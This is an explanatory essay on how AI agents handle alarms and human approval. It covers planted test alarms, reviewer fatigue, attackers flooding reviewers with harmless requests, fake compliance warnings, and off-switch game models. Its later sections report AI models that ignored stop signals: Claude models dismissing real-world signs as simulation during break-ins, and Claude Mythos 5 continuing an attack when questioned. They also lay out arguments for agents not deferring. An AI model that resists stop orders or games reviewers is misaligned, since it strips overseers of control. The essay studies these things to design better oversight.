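One rule is to check a small random share of the alarms that the agent would otherwise ignore. Suppose a check costs 2 units, so the warehouse agent is right to ignore its leak alarms, but the rule makes it check 5% of them. The agent would then make about 25 checks per 10,000 readings, at a cost of 50 units. On average, these checks would find about half a leak and prevent about 47 units of loss, so the rule's net cost would be about 3 units.

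Checking 25 alarms lets the agent notice a large change in precision. If ageing valves had raised the alarm's precision from 1.9% to 16%, 25 checks would find no true alarm only about 1% of the time (0.84 to the power of 25). A single true alarm would be weak evidence of a change, because 25 checks find at least one 38% of the time at the old precision. Three or more would be convincing, because that happens about 79% of the time at 16% precision and about 1% of the time at 1.9%.

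Random checks are poor at detecting small changes in an alarm's precision. If precision doubled from 1.9% to 3.8%, 25 checks would still find no true alarms 38% of the time, compared with 62% before. The agent would need roughly 800 checks to distinguish the two rates reliably, which would take more than 300,000 readings.

The checks should also cover every sensor. A few track sections on the Washington Metro produced most of the alarms, so a 5% sample of alarms would mostly have sent crews to those sections and could easily have missed a section that had just become dangerous.

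### Planted alarms

True alarms are so rare that random checks seldom show how a responder would treat one. A designer can find out by planting a harmless test that looks like a real hazard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of this kind on people. In manual mode, Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, asks the user to approve commands. These requests resemble alarms that are nearly always false, and users approve 97% of them.

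Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the total to 89.6%. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less at stake than people working on their own code. The announcement also gives no false-alarm rate for the checker in this experiment, which matters because a checker could catch every dangerous command by blocking all commands.

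Planted alarms could test AI agents too. If an agent responded correctly to 25 tests out of 25, its designer could be 95% confident that it responds correctly to at least 89% of such alarms. But the agent should not count the tests as evidence about its detector. If the designer added 25 planted alarms to the usual 509 and the agent counted them as true, it would estimate that 6.5% of alarms are true instead of 1.9%.

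An agent that knows some alarms are tests may dismiss a real alarm as another test. The Claude models that broke into real companies made a similar mistake when they dismissed signs that they were on the real internet as part of a simulation. Tests are therefore useful only if the agent has to respond the same way whether or not it suspects a test.

### Reserved checks and automatic trips

In the earlier example with three sensors, the agent gave all 200 of its checks to temperature alarms because it estimated that each check would prevent slightly more loss there than on leak alarms. A designer could reserve 20 checks for leaks. This would add less than 3 units of loss if the agent's figures are right, but would prevent about 3,700 units if a leak actually does 10,000 units of harm.

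The reserve works even better if the agent can see the vapour readings and checks the strongest first. It should still check a few at random, or it will learn nothing about weaker readings. A reserve also gives some protection against an attacker, who could no longer use up the leak checks by setting off thousands of door alarms, though a flood of leak alarms could still use them up.

For the most severe hazards, a designer can remove the agent's discretion with an automatic trip, a fixed rule that stops an activity when a reading crosses a limit. Suppose closing an aisle prevents all the harm from a leak there but loses 5 units of work. The trip then breaks even at a precision of 5%, meaning that 5% of the alarms that trigger it are real leaks. If the aisle closed at every one of the 509 alarms, the total loss would be about 2,600 units, compared with 1,000 from ignoring them all. If it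 closed only at the 20 or so strongest readings, 31% of which are real leaks, the trips would lose about 98 units of work and prevent about 614 units of harm.

Claude Code has several fixed rules. For example, its automated checker should never approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that must leave automatic mode or run the command themselves. The program also returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in one session.

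False alarms alone can trigger counting rules like these. If the checker wrongly blocked 1% of harmless actions, and its errors were independent, the chance of it blocking three given harmless actions in a row would be one in a million, but a session would reach twenty blocks after about 2,000 harmless actions. The agent would then hand its decisions to a person, who may be worse at spotting danger than the checker. That person might be more alert than Anthropic's testers because they would have seen fewer requests, but the study did not measure this.

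False alarms can also lead people to remove the rule. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files partly to user review. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 they had approved a request that did not make clear how it would affect their files.

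### Passing alarms to people

Many companies now ask for human approval only when the stakes are high. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Perplexity and Anthropic identify approval fatigue, in which users get used to requests and approve them without scrutiny, as a core weakness of human review.

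Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how often an agent should ask a reviewer who gets tired. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, deliberately including many difficult cases, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Simple rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, while the others ran automatically. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action was

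reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews beyond the reviewer's capacity)

For example, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches everything in the first 25 reviews, but the catch rate falls to 60% by the 45th review and is 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to pass on | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are passed on |
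|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, passing on every action was less safe than passing on about two-thirds of them. The risk scores were real model outputs, but the tiring reviewer was simulated. Turan assumed the shape of the reviewer's decline, and the result follows from that assumption. Turan also had a language model play three different reviewers, who agreed only moderately about which actions were risky (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

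The result also depends on the order of the queue. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches a fifth of the dangerous actions, so if the reviewer could see the riskiest actions first, sending more actions for review would never let more danger through. The damage comes from routine actions that arrive earlier and use up the reviewer's attention. A team with a backlog can sort it by risk, but an agent that needs permission for its next step usually cannot wait.

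An attacker could exploit this by sending many harmless requests before a malicious one. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, a guard that passed on 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless requests. A guard that passed on only 26% kept the attacker's success rate at zero until about 100 harmless requests. But the second guard has a higher threshold, so it helps only if the malicious action still scores above that threshold.

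Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). Its simulated reviewers improve briefly as they warm up, then decline. A program that learned to divide image-classification tasks between an AI and such a reviewer did better than either alone. This supports sharing the work, but it is no more direct evidence of how real people tire.

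### How real reviewers change

The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is the closest real measurement of such a decline, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked through quickly from the start.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed reviewers over a longer period, analysing 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people who had each reviewed such code at least ten times. From the earliest tenth of their reviews to the latest, the share approved rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

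Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on. The study did not measure code quality. If the agents had improved, approving more of their work with fewer comments could have been sensible.

Better information can help reviewers. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which looks harmless unless the reviewer knows it contains the raw invoices.

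| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Organising those facts better may also have helped, but the difference between the last two displays could easily be chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also spent twice as long on each request as they did with a short description.

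### The off-switch game

A person's order to stop is also an alarm, and it can be false. If people make this many mistakes, should an agent judge whether to obey them? *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this choice with a simple model. A robot wants the best outcome for a human but is unsure whether the action it is considering is good, while the human knows. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

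If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, because the human allows good actions and stops bad ones. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. So a robot can have a reason to leave its off switch working even without a separate instruction to obey.

Now suppose the human makes mistakes. An action has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. The human stops 95% of harmful actions but also wrongly stops a share *f* of good ones. The average values are:

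acting alone = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

waiting = 0.9 × 10 × (1 − *f*) − 0.1 × 0.05 × 50 = 9(1 − *f*) − 0.25

Waiting is better when 9(1 − *f*) − 0.25 > 4, so *f* must be below 4.75/9, or about 53%. The robot should defer even to someone who wrongly stops half of its good actions, because a harmful action loses five times as much as a good one gains.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the model to any set of beliefs about the action, with separate human error rates for good and bad actions. In this example, waiting is better than acting alone if 5 × (share of harmful actions stopped) is greater than 9 × (share of good actions stopped). This is equivalent to the break-even rule for alarms. A wrong stop loses 10 units and a right one saves 50, so the robot should obey as long as more than one stop in six is correct.

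The table applies the same gains and losses to the error rates measured in real people. For Anthropic's testers, the assumed rate of wrongly rejecting harmless commands is 3%, the share of all requests that ordinary users reject.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions stopped | Good actions stopped | Average value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45% | 8% | 5.5 |
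| Hossain and colleagues, best display | 76% | 14% | 6.5 |
| Anthropic, early in a session | 17% | 3% | 4.6 |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more requests | 5% | 3% | 4.0 |

Acting alone is also worth 4.0, so by the end of a long session, asking for approval adds nothing to the average result. If the person's time has any value, the robot would do better not to ask. These are rough figures from artificial tasks, but they show how a poorly designed approval system can give an agent a good reason to ignore people.

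### Overconfidence and hidden information

An agent also sees less reason to defer if it underestimates the danger. If it puts the chance of harm at 1% when the true figure is 10%, it will calculate that it should wait only if the human wrongly stops fewer than 4.8% of good actions, when the correct threshold is 53%. An agent that has learned to discount alarms after a long run of harmless outcomes may therefore start to discount people's objections too.

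A robot that is certain an action is good will defer to the human only if the human never makes a mistake. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think a robot should always defer. For example, they argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

Designers could make a robot more willing to wait by making it less certain, but this can also make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. With another source of information, the robot might prefer to disable its off switch, learn more, then decide for itself.

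Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, studied robots that learn people's preferences from examples of their choices. They proved that if the human makes mistakes, a robot has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain about what the human wants, though uncertainty alone may not be enough. They ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 imperfect choices. Robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes deferred, while one that used only its best estimate never did. If communication carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty will not defer even to a human who makes no mistakes, because it expects to learn nothing.

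*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the original game's assumption that the human knows everything relevant. In one example, a human wants an AI to delete some files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the AI knows whether its code is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the value of running the code for each.

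| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human should stop it on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and allow it on version 2.0, where the average is +2. This gives an overall average of 1. If the AI instead runs old code immediately and waits only when it has new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. So even an AI that has exactly the same goals as a perfectly rational human can have a reason not to wait.

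Giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a version with three operating systems, letting the human see the full version number improved the average result from 1 to 1.33, but the AI's best strategy was then to wait less often. If the AI in this model tells the human everything it knows, it can always defer without losing value. If it has only a limited set of possible messages, more communication can also lead it to defer less. Real reviewers cannot absorb everything, so summaries like the one Hossain and colleagues tested are important.

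### Should an agent obey when it knows better?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues against blind obedience. It models a human who repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions but sometimes chooses badly. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that uses all the orders so far to estimate what the human wants, then takes the action that best fits that estimate.

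If its model of the human is right, the second robot does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and better if the human makes mistakes, but it must sometimes disobey to gain anything. Each order contains some error, but the robot can learn from many orders and recognise one that does not fit the rest. Its advantage is eventually largest with the least reliable humans, although it takes longer to learn from them.

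The result can reverse if the robot's model is wrong. Milli and colleagues tested robots whose models left out some things the human cared about. These robots disobeyed more often than they should have, and could do worse than the robot that always obeyed. A warehouse agent unaware that vapour harms the neighbours might treat a sensible order to close an aisle as a mistake. Adding irrelevant considerations did much less harm, since it made the robot more obedient at first and did not stop it from eventually learning what the human wanted.

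A robot may be able to detect that its model is incomplete. Milli and colleagues had a robot obey its first ten orders while it checked whether its model could explain them. If too many orders didn't fit the model, the robot kept obeying. This improved its results when the model was incomplete and did no lasting harm when the model was right. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

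There is a stronger argument for requiring agents to always obey stop orders. A stop order matters only when the agent would otherwise continue, often because it thinks the action is safe. If the agent may dismiss any order it thinks is wrong, then mistakenly believing the action is safe can also lead it to dismiss the order. Claude Mythos 5 illustrated this danger. When questioned about its attack, it did not stop but lowered its estimate of the chance that the target was real.

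The loss from following the rule can be small. In the earlier example, suppose the human wrongly stops 60% of good actions, slightly too many for waiting to be worthwhile. Obeying every stop then gives an average of 3.35 per action, compared with 4 for acting alone, a loss of 0.65. But if the chance of harm is really 30%, acting alone gives −8 and waiting gives 2.05, a gain of about 10. The rule is therefore worth having if the agent underestimates the risk in this way more than about 6% of the time. An agent that knew how often it was wrong could adjust for its errors without the rule, but the rule also protects against an agent that doesn't know.

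Deferring to a human does more harm if the human is slow, absent or not who they claim to be. Uber's test car identified the emergency about a second before the crash, too late to ask anyone. In Xiao's experiments, outsiders stopped agents from doing legitimate work by planting fake compliance warnings. An agent should therefore be required to obey orders from people it can identify as authorised, rather than any text that contains an order to stop.

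An agent can obey every order to stop without obeying every order to act. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot guide dog that should refuse when its blind owner tells it to cross the road while a car is running a red light. The paper argues that machines should give reasons for refusing and that people should be able to overrule some refusals. Under its scheme, users may overrule a refusal that protects only themselves, but not one that protects others nearby, who have not agreed to the risk.

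Stopping is not always safe. If a warehouse robot is carrying a leaking drum when someone presses its off switch, halting in the aisle may do more harm than taking the drum outside. Designers who want an agent to obey every stop command therefore have to decide in advance what it should do when told to stop during each task, and test that it can do so safely.
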